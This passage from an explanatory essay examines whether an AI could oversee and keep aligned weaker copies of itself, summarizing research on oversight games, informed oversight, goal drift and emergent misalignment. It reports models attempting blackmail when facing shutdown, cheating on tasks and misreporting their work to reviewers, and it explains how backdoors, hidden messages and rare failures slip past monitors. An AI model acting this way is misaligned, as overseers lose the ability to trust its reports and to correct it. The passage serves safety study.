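Premise 2 also covers changing the copy, and the same research shows what that can add. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from a company's email that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions in its activations that correspond to words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

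A parent could use this technique on a copy that behaves well only because it can tell the parent is watching. Developers can use it too, as they did in this case.

The researchers also influenced a model's silent reasoning by training only what it would say if interrupted. They stopped the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections that expressed certain ethical principles. Its behavior on uninterrupted tasks improved, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during those tasks. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement went away. A parent could write reflections that express its own goals and train a copy on them, but it would first have to put those goals into words, and the evidence that a model can do that is weak.

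### Finding a quirk and reading a goal

In all of these experiments, the researchers had planted the behavior or the secret word themselves, so they could mark each guess right or wrong. In *AuditBench*, a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one is a success. An auditor without an answer key wouldn't know which of the ten to believe, although it could test each one on the model. The researchers using the Jacobian lens singled out "reward" and "bias" because they already knew the objective. The full list also included words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and it would take a very good guess to get from that list to a plan to please biased scoring systems.

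Several of the planted behaviors are also habits rather than goals. A model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on may not be trying to achieve anything. The secret loyalty to Russia and the objective in Marks and colleagues' model are closer to goals, because they can guide choices in situations that training didn't cover.

No published method identifies a network's goals as fully as the optimistic argument requires. Such a method would have to predict what the system will pursue in unfamiliar situations and how it will trade one aim against another, and show whether it has missed anything. Current tools describe what makes a feature respond, answer questions the auditor has thought to ask, or list words. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a network can contain behavior that no efficient test will find.

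The parent can partly avoid the problem by asking only whether the copy differs from the parent in a way the parent would mind. The parent's own network then replaces the missing answer key. But if the comparison turns up a difference, the parent needs some way of reading goals to decide whether the difference affects what the copy wants. Student A likes bending metal and student B likes finished clips. Both spend all day making clips by bending metal, so a list of the words in their activations would probably include "bend", "metal" and "clip" for both. The list would not show which of these each student is working toward.

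## Testing a copy that is weaker than its tester

Premise 3 is that the parent is clever enough to check whether the copy behaves as it should. Most research on supervising AI systems, a field called *scalable oversight*, assumes that the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. Here the parent is stronger, so premise 3 seems the most likely of the three to be true.

A tester that is more capable than the copy can judge the copy's work because it could have done the same work, usually better. It will catch many lies that the copy thinks are convincing, and it can often work out what the copy is planning. But a test can still fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The tester may never put the copy in the situation where it would misbehave. The copy may know something about its own work that the tester doesn't. And if the copy misbehaves once in ten million decisions,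 the tester will probably never see it happen.

### Rating overseers and deceivers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from deceiving it or escaping, and measured how much ability helps each side. They were mainly concerned with weak Guards facing strong Houdinis, but they matched the models against each other in both roles, so the results also cover strong Guards facing weak Houdinis.

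| Game | The Houdini's task | The Guard's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Pose as a villager while secretly killing the five real ones | Work out who the killer is and vote to remove them | Guard |
| Debate | Argue for one of two opposing answers | Pick the right answer without seeing the source text | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Alter a program so that it fails on one chosen input but still passes its tests | Say whether the program contains a backdoor | Houdini |
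| Wargames | Play an AI that is trying to break out | Play the side that is trying to contain it | Guard |

Each model got two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard therefore wins about 76 percent of games with a 200-point advantage, 91 percent with 400 points, and 99 percent with 800 points.

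The 91 percent applies to a 400-point advantage in skill at the game itself. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. For each role in each game, they fitted a line relating skill in the game to general ability. A slope of 1 means that skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and a slope of 0 means that general ability makes no difference. The lines can have a flat stretch at the bottom, where models are too weak to play properly, and another at the top, where no model can play any better.

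Suppose a parent and its copy start out equally matched, and the parent then weakens the copy by 400 points of general ability. The parent's own rating doesn't change. The copy's rating as a Houdini falls by 400 times the Houdini slope, so that slope alone determines how much the parent gains.

| Houdini slope | Fall in the copy's game rating | Parent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
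| 0.5 | 200 | 76% |
| 1 | 400 | 91% |
| 2 | 800 | 99% |

These slopes are illustrations, but they show that games that look promising to human overseers can be poor for a parent. Humans overseeing a more capable AI want a small Houdini slope, so that a more capable deceiver gains little, whereas a parent wants a large one, so that a less capable deceiver loses a lot. In Debate, the debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability. By that measure, a much weaker copy would be about as good as the parent at arguing for a wrong answer, and the parent would have to rely entirely on its own skill as a judge.

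Backdoor Code has the steeper Houdini slope, and the parent's advantage there comes from the weaker copy's difficulty in building backdoors that work. The researchers used 225 competition-level programming problems. The Houdini thought up five ideas for a backdoor, built the best one, and named the input that would trigger it. It had up to five attempts, but models of every level often failed to produce a working backdoor. More capable models succeeded more often, but against the same Guard, their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection.

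A weak copy is less of a threat in this game mainly because it struggles to write sabotage that works. When its sabotage does work, it is about as hard to spot as a stronger model's, so a weak system's deceptions may not always be clumsy.

More capable models made better Guards in all four games, which gives premise 3 limited support. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so any claim about a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond the data, including the paper's own estimates. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger than the original overseer, the paper estimates that oversight with the best number of intermediate overseers succeeds 9.4 percent of the time in Wargames and 51.7 percent in Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. Subtracting these figures from 100 would not show how often a stronger overseer succeeds, because the Guard and Houdini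 roles follow different fitted lines. The Houdinis also deceived only because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues say that models trained to behave adversarially would make a more realistic test.

A parent that catches 91 percent of its copies' attempts to cheat would still have a problem if it has many copies. Even if it shuts down any copy it catches, a copy's first attempt gets past it about 1 time in 11. If 10,000 copies share the same disposition to cheat and each makes one attempt, about 900 succeed.

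### When being cleverer no longer helps

Engels and colleagues tested their rating method on a simple counting game. Two players take turns, each adding between one and four numbers to a count that begins at 1, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The weakest models often made illegal moves. Stronger models played better until they found the winning strategy, after which extra ability made no difference. The strongest models had systematically higher ratings as first player than as second player.

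In some games, a first player who knows the winning strategy beats a second player of any intelligence. If a parent AI is in the second player's position when it checks its copies, a copy doesn't need to match the parent, only to be good enough for its own easier task. Whether the parent is in that position depends on the work being checked. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, which favors the parent. But in some kinds of work, it is easy to do the wrong thing and very hard for anyone else to notice.

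### Facts that only the copy has

An overseer that trains an agent by rewarding its actions may reward the wrong ones even if it is smarter than the agent, because the agent knows something about what it did that the overseer doesn't. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, named this the *informed oversight* problem. His original example was plagiarism. An agent that copies a painting from a large library knows which one it copied, while the overseer sees only the finished picture and would have to search the library to find the original.

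The forum post *informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A chooses an action y, and B gives A a reward B(y). B wants A to maximize U(y), the action's true value to B. The arrangement works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict when B's score will be too high or too low. A's best way to earn reward is then to do what B wants. If A can predict B's mistakes, it can exploit them. This can happen even though B is smarter, because A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never had.

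In the post's first example, B wants A to fill in part of a Sudoku grid with squares that fit some complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and gives B a few squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions probably won't contain those squares, so it can't tell whether A's squares belong to a real solution. In the second example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't distinguish a picture with a hidden message from one without, it has to give both the same score, and A has no incentive to leave the messages out.

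A third example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. B values only strings that the function produces from an input starting with 111. A can easily make one. But B can't tell what input a string came from, and no realistic gain in intelligence would let it, so it can't reward A correctly.

The paper clip parent could easily run into the same problem. Suppose it tells a copy to choose ten clips at random from each day's production for inspection. The copy learns that good clips earn reward, so it picks ten good ones. The parent examines them expertly and finds nothing wrong. The clips don't show how the copy chose them, so the parent could keep inspecting these samples without finding out that a third of the production is bent.

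Christiano's own plan for training AI, *iterated amplification*, relies on an overseer that should always be more capable than the AI it trains. At first a person trains a weak AI, which is easy because the person is smarter. Once the AI becomes useful, the person works with several copies of it as assistants. This team is more capable than any single copy, so it can train the next version, and the process repeats with copies of that version. The overseer's position is close to that of a parent AI with weaker copies, and the problem of informed oversight still arises.

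Critics objected that the overseer in such a scheme sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power, so it is unclear what the overseer could miss. Christiano answered that an overseer can observe everything the agent observes without understanding everything the agent understands. His example was an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Training adjusts the agent's weights over a very large number of cases, and the agent ends up with knowledge about attacks that nobody deliberately put there. The overseer can study the same cases but is not guaranteed to notice the same patterns.

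The overseer only has to understand the facts the agent has learned, not the whole agent. Christiano contrasted this with linear regression, which fits a line to data. A person may find it hard to choose the line by hand, but the finished line probably contains no information that the person lacks.

How hard it is for a parent to test a copy depends on how the parent made it. A copy that runs the parent's weights with less thinking time has learned nothing in training that the parent has not. It has private knowledge only of what it has seen and thought since it started work, and much of that is in its written record. The parent can read the record or run the copy again on the same inputs. But a distilled copy that has spent months learning to run one bending machine may have learned to tell from the sound of the motor which coils of wire will snap, while the parent, though more capable in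 general, has never heard the motor.

*Informed oversight* considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its actions, but notes that B would then have to understand how A's mind is built. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such understanding is easiest when the copy comes from the parent's own weights. But the parent would still have to read many activations, and a copy's reason for choosing ten particular clips may be spread across many steps.

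*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a remedy that requires only a small chance of catching the agent. Suppose a forbidden action gains the copy a reward g, and the parent detects it with probability p. If the parent subtracts a penalty L whenever it detects one, the copy's expected gain is

g − p · L,

which is negative if L is larger than g/p. With a gain of 1 and a detection rate of 1 in 1,000, a penalty over 1,000 makes the forbidden action a bad bet. The essay credits the principle to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain.

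A large but rarely applied penalty works best on a copy that takes it into account when choosing what to do. Suppose each forbidden action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being penalized. A copy that learns only from the rewards it receives could take the action 100 times in training and still have about a 90 percent chance of never being penalized, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.905. In that case, training has rewarded the habit 100 times. The parent could explain the penalty in advance, and a language model can follow the arithmetic, but the warning may not deter a copy that has learned some goal other than reward. False alarms are also a problem. If the detector wrongly flags one honest action in 10,000, a penalty of 1,000 reduces an honest copy's reward by an average of 0.1 per action.

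### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the parent knows everything its copy knows and can recognize every failure instantly. It still has to see a failure to recognize it. Let p be the probability that the copy fails on any one decision. If the parent runs n independent tests, the probability that all of them come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a copy fails each test independently with a small probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 percent when pn ≈ 3, so after n clean tests the parent can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, does not depend on the parent's intelligence.

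Suppose the parent runs 100,000 tests and the copy passes every one. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 100,000. If the parent puts 10,000 copies to work and each makes 100 decisions a day, together they make a million decisions a day. At the upper bound, they fail 30 times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
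| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 0.3 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.7 in a billion | 0.0027, or one a year |

The copies make 365 million decisions a year, so to be confident of less than one expected failure a year, the parent needs about 3 × 365 million, or 1.1 billion, tests without a failure. If a test takes as much computation as a real decision, that is as much as all 10,000 copies use in three years. For a fleet of any size, the parent needs about three times as many failure-free tests as the fleet makes decisions in the period it wants to cover.

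Thirty failures a day may not matter if each one wastes a clip, but the risk is more serious if a single failure does permanent damage. For recurring risks, Engels and colleagues give the chance of avoiding disaster through N occasions as (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance of disaster on each occasion. If p is 3 in 100,000, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to one half after about 23,000 decisions, which the fleet would make in 33 minutes.

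Engels and colleagues compare the study of oversight with other dangerous technologies. US regulators require a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 flight hours for civil aircraft, and core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. Engineers calculate the reactor figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and from the ways one breakdown can lead to another, rather than by running reactors for 30,000 years without an accident. A trained network has no comparable list of parts, so the parent would have to rely much more on tests.

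The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. A parent that copied its own weights has some reason to expect a very low rate before running any tests, and this is a fair argument for trusting the copies. But that confidence comes from how the parent made the copies, and the tests have added little to it.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Copies with the same weights tend to fail in the same situations, so an average can hide how unevenly failures are spread. If something unusual happens in every factory on the same day and all 10,000 copies respond badly once, the average for the year is about 27 failures a day, even if there were none on the other 364 days. The parent can catch and correct failures spread across the year, but it may not have time to respond when they all happen at once.

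### Tests from the wrong conditions

The 3/n rule holds only if the parent draws its tests from the conditions in which the copies will work. Student B learned from the parent's outputs to want finished clips, so it casts them when it has a mold. If 1 real decision in 1,000 includes a mold but no test does, student B passes all 100,000 tests, and would pass a billion. At work it meets a mold 1,000 times a day. If it chooses casting with probability 0.9, it goes against the parent's goal about 900 times a day, which is thirty times the upper bound that the tests seemed to establish.

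More generally, if a share w of the copies' work is in situations that the tests left out, and they fail there at rate q, their overall failure rate is

(1 − w) · p + w · q.

Clean tests lower p but give no information about q. The parent could instead estimate w by checking how often its copies meet something unlike anything in the tests. This is useful, but the parent has to decide what counts as unlike. It may mistake something new for something familiar, such as a mold on the workbench for another piece of equipment.

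The parent needs fewer tests if it looks for situations where the copy is likely to fail, instead of choosing tests at random. If it finds a set of tests in which the copy would fail 1,000 times as often as it does at work, 1.1 million of those tests without a failure give the same assurance as 1.1 billion ordinary tests without one. A parent that understands its copies well should be much better at this than a person, and it can run the search on many instances of itself at once.

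The parent still has to guess what kind of failure to look for, and it can't confirm the factor of 1,000 without seeing some failures. The agent in the auditing experiments with internal access had the same problem. It was good at checking its ideas but often failed to think of the right one. A flaw the copy inherited may be especially hard for the parent to imagine, because the parent would do the same thing and see nothing odd in it. Such a flaw may not harm the parent if it is part of what the parent wants. But if it is a plain mistake, such as misreading a certain kind of instruction, both will make it.

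A copy could also behave differently when it realizes that it is being tested. The parent's greater ability helps a lot here because it can build more convincing tests. The parent can also disguise tests as ordinary work, or check a random selection of the copy's real decisions. Checking real decisions shows how the copy behaves in actual use, but any failure it reveals has already happened.

### Checking the work as it happens

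Since no realistic number of tests can rule out rare failures, a parent will probably also want to supervise its copies while they work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a supervision method for overseers that may be weaker than the agent. It combines techniques that make an agent cautious with *conformal* techniques, which use cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. The method has formal guarantees for agents that take many steps in a row.

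A parent could use a similar method more easily than a weak overseer, because it can judge the known cases more accurately. But in their basic form, conformal guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and student B breaks that assumption when someone installs a mold. A parent that supervises a copy during its work can stop it partway through. The parent can make the copy wait for approval before any irreversible step, and such steps may be rare enough for the parent to check every one.

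The simplest form of supervision is to have a second instance of a model review the first one's work. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described how well this works in practice, drawing mainly on its author's experience with two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on long, difficult tasks done without supervision. The models often exaggerated their achievements, left out parts of the task and reported that they had finished. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

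Review by another instance helped. When the reviewer had instructions to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases. On harder ones, Redwood Research found four problems that kept coming back:

1. When a model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to much gentler reviews.
2. Some write-ups persuaded reviewers that the model had accomplished something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was looking for the exact kind of cheating involved.
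3. A reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better.
4. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and described what kind.

Redwood Research thinks that with sensible instructions the remaining failures come from reviewers being "surprisingly gullible" and from misleading reports by the models that did the work. When a reviewer found something missing, the working model often made excuses, such as saying that the part was for future work or that there was no time, although there was no deadline. These excuses often satisfied the reviewer. The post's author had not seen the models tell clear, deliberate lies. When a user asked whether the models had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

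The evidence is one researcher's experience and colleagues' impressions, and the author notes that this way of using the models probably makes such problems more common. The models were also checking their equals. A parent is stronger than its copies, so a parent that cares about the result would plausibly do much better.

Some of the problems would shrink. The parent can write the reviewers' instructions itself, which removes the first problem unless it lets its copies arrange their own reviews. A more capable reviewer should be harder to fool with a confident write-up, and it can often redo part of the work to check the result. Redwood Research finds this behavior more common when models work near their limits, so the parent can also give its copies tasks well within their ability. But the parent wants to hand over as much work as possible, which will push it to assign tasks near those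 limits.

The third problem would remain for any parent that makes mistakes, because choosing the best-looking results also selects for successful cheating. Suppose 100 copies attempt the same hard task. Eighty work honestly, and their results deserve and receive a score of 60. Twenty cheat, and their results deserve 30 but appear to deserve 80. The parent's reviewers catch 15 of the 20 cheats, which is a good rate. If the parent then keeps the ten best-looking results, it keeps the 5 missed cheats and 5 honest results. Cheats make up about 6 percent of the 85 results that passed review, but half of those the parent keeps.

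If the parent also trains its copies on the results it selects, it teaches them to cheat in ways that its reviewers miss. Redwood Research suspects that the behavior arose in a similar way, through poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. A parent that grades its copies' work would be in the same position as the company that trained it. It would make fewer grading mistakes on easy work, but its copies would learn from the mistakes that remained.

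Whether a parent "cares about the result" is also complicated, because a parent with 10,000 copies can't review everything in one run and has to send instances of itself to do the reviewing. Each instance must care enough to do a tedious job properly. Redwood Research describes models that seem to look for excuses to stop after working for a long time, and it suspects that a mixture of learned habits causes this rather than deliberate intention. A parent could sincerely say that it wants careful reviews while its reviewing instances skim, for the same reason that a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior. If the parent has learned to aim at appearing successful, it may even be satisfied with copies that only appear to do good work.

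Redwood Research expects the problems to shrink, and sees about a 70 percent chance that this behavior will be greatly reduced within a year on work like the author's. It thinks similar behavior is very likely to persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, where human experts often disagree and checking a result isn't much easier than producing it. On such tasks, a stronger reviewer may have no better standard to judge by than a weaker one.

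The parent can measure how good its reviewers are by hiding known faults in the work they review. If they find 170 out of 200, their detection rate is about 85 percent, and at that rate they would reduce 30 failures a day to between 4 and 5. A second, separate review would reduce this to less than one, provided the two reviewers miss different things, but two instances with the same weights will often miss the same things. The 85 percent also applies only to the kinds of fault the parent thought to hide.

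## Whether copies keep the goals they were given

A test result describes a copy as it was when tested. Once it starts work, the copy may learn from experience, run for weeks without a break, and deal with people who don't want what its parent wants. Stabilizing means keeping the copy's goal in place through all of this.

### Three ways a copy can stop serving its parent

Suppose the paper clip parent sends a copy that likes bending metal to run a distant factory, and a month later finds it casting clips. The copy's goal may have shifted because it kept learning at the factory, which changed its weights so that it now wants finished clips. Or its goal may be intact but overridden by its context. Perhaps it had to cast clips for a week during a wire shortage, and it keeps casting them because that week is still in its record. Or it may still want to bend as much metal as it can, but have wrongly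 concluded that selling cast clips is the quickest way to pay for more wire.

The parent sees the same molds in each case but needs a different remedy.

| What happened | Where the fault lies | Remedy | Effect of the copy's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal shifted | Weights | Restore the earlier weights | Disputed, but may make it less likely |
| The context overrode the goal | Instructions and record of past work | Clear or rewrite them | Usually makes it worse |
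| The copy misjudged | Reasoning | More thinking time, or a question to the parent | Makes it worse |

A weaker copy has worse judgment almost by definition, but misjudgment is the easiest of these faults for a parent to handle. A stronger reviewer is good at spotting bad reasoning in honest work, and a copy that has only made a mistake has no reason to resist correction. The effect of weakness on the other two faults is less obvious, and researchers have run experiments on both.

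### Stock traders under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The model then received news articles about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These pushed it toward the other goal, but none included an order to switch.

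The drift score compares two runs. Let φ_b be the share of the budget that the model puts into stocks that fit its goal when nobody pressures it, and φ_e the same share under pressure. Then

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if the result is negative. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

With the profit goal and plain instructions, the weaker models drifted less. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With the emissions goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case, and made a larger relative difference to the more capable models. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into these models. Such an appeal may make a trained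 disposition conflict with an instruction. If a parent's goal is already in the copy's weights, the trained disposition might support that goal.

Weaker models had more trouble when the goal changed partway through. In another version of the experiment, the instructions told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to minimize emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after a profit phase of 64 trading quarters, which took up more than 90,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs that required a switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling stocks that no longer fit the goal than at buying ones that did.

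To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the profit phase. When they replaced it with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced only the model's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that a model tends to copy the pattern of its earlier behavior, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

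Models also continued each other's work. GPT-4o mini kept closer to its goal when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after its own profit phases. Most of these differences were not significant either. A later study looked at this kind of handover more closely.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at roughly zero drift for 30 quarters. The researchers then had the newer models continue the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Across all the stock-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.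 In a second simulation, where the model decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after continuing a similar record.

These results suggest that drift can spread from a weak system to a strong one, and so from a copy to its parent. If the parent takes over a copy's unfinished job and reads the whole record, it reads many examples of the wrong behavior. It would do better to take over only the state of the job, without the copy's reasoning.

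Menon and colleagues also ran a test close to the case of a copy that differs only in thinking less. They let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when it could reason first and consistently kept to the old one when it could not. A parent that gives its copies little time to think may therefore find them still pursuing an old goal after it has given them a new one. But when the instructions called for a switch after 32 quarters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled to hold to the right goal with or without reasoning. Smaller models did not always do worse, since GPT-5 mini resisted the drifted record about as well as GPT-5.1 in the simplest handover.

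Some of what looks like an overridden goal is misjudgment. In several runs, the models named the right goal and put all new money into the right stocks, but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but GPT-5 mini stopped doing it once the instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal, so it had apparently misunderstood what the goal covered. A parent can test its copies the same way. If a clearer instruction fixes the behavior, the copy probably misunderstood its goal rather than abandoned it.

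Both studies gave models their goals through instructions, and neither tested goals acquired in training, which a copy would inherit from its parent. Arike and colleagues list this as a limitation. A goal in the weights can't fade as the record grows longer, but it also can't be stronger than training made it. Nobody has run the stock simulation on a model whose learned preferences were the goal.

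### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Further training can change a copy's behavior in ways unrelated to what it is being taught. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending crimes and praising dictators. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6 percent of answers to 48 they had fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone was not responsible.

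A copy learns narrow lessons from its work, and these could change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a copy working at a factory might learn from its rewards that nobody checks the safety log, and start filling it in without doing the inspections. If that lesson also made it careless or dishonest in general, the parent AI could not trust its other work either.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once after being told the speaker was reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. The difference in activations shows how the model represents the speaker's character. The differences from four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, pointed in largely the same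 direction. The model thus seems to use one internal representation of recklessness across many subjects, and harmful training on any one of them can strengthen it.

Nadaf tested this by removing those directions from the activations throughout the harmful training. Misaligned answers on unrelated questions fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. A parent or its developers could look for these directions in the parent's network before it sends out copies. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a copy protected in this way might not learn its job. Three attempts to edit the weights after training failed to remove the problem. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects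 did more broad damage than the sum of the damage from each subject alone, so copies that do varied work may be at greater risk.

### Does a smaller copy shift more easily?

Two studies from 2026 compared emergent misalignment across models of different sizes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ after it, its shift is

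(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for misbehavior that the training used up. A rise from 10 to 55 percent is a shift of 0.5. Models that trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
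| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

The table shows no clear relationship with size, and the two extremes may have causes unrelated to size. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability in training, which may explain some of its bad answers. Qwen3.8's unusual design kept the training method from reaching part of the network.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that larger models tended to become more misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, compared each with a version trained on secure code, and trained each open model twice with different random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3 (235 billion) were the only open models that became misaligned both times. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, and it was 0.90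 when the training data was reckless medical advice.

The studies are compatible, because the largest model in the table above has 70 billion weights and the correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found comes mainly from models with over 200 billion. If a parent has several hundred billion weights and its copies have ten billion, the copies may be less prone to this kind of shift, which would make weakness an advantage. But the evidence is thin, covering only 13 models from different families with different training. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion weights in which the larger ones tended to be less misaligned, although that result was not statistically significant. No comparison has used a parent and its own compressed copy. A quantized copy might be about as susceptible as the parent, even if it is cheaper to run.

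*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, gives a different argument for making copies weaker. In the essay's account, a language model can play many characters, and training selects the ones that do well. A weak model could try to play a superintelligent AI that hides its real aims, but it would play the part badly, so training would select against that character. As models become more capable, the same character starts to do well. On this view, a weaker copy will tend to go wrong in ways that its parent can see. The essay also says that overseeing systems less capable than oneself "should not be that hard".

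The author worries more about long-running work in which a system earns reward for results, such as running a business. Such work favors systems that gather resources and avoid interruption. Even a weak copy would be subject to this pressure if it ran a factory and learned from its profits. The author thinks developers have barely encountered this problem because they do little training of this kind. A fleet of copies that learn on the job would do a lot of it.

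### Preventing and repairing a shift

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early. They saved each model several times during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In the runs where misalignment appeared, stopping just before it preserved an average of 93 percent of the skill. All 12 models trained on medical advice became misaligned, and none could keep 90 percent of the skill and stay aligned. The subject seems to explain the difference, since reckless advice about patients is already close to a general disregard for people's safety. A parent would have the same trouble when a copy's job closely involves the values the parent wants to protect.

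In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results from adjusting training. They tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, and none clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. But they found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. If that holds more generally, a parent could predict the situations where a copy is most likely to give misaligned answers and test those first.

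Repairing a copy after it has become misaligned has had partial success. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. They then took an honesty vector from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it ran. This lowered the rate to 24.2 percent with one method of adding the vector and 20.8 percent with another. The original model is in the parent's position here, because its activations help correct a misaligned copy.

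Trying to repair a copy can also hide its fault. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some treatments left models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. The same could happen when a parent retrains a drifted copy until it passes the old tests. The parent can avoid this risk by restoring the weights from before the shift, if it kept them.

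### Vouching for a weaker reasoner

The experiments concern networks whose goals nobody can read. Theorists have also studied agents whose goals and reasoning are completely explicit, and asked whether such an agent could trust another one it built. The best-known treatment is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013). A design "tiles" if an agent that follows it would approve of building another agent that follows it too, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

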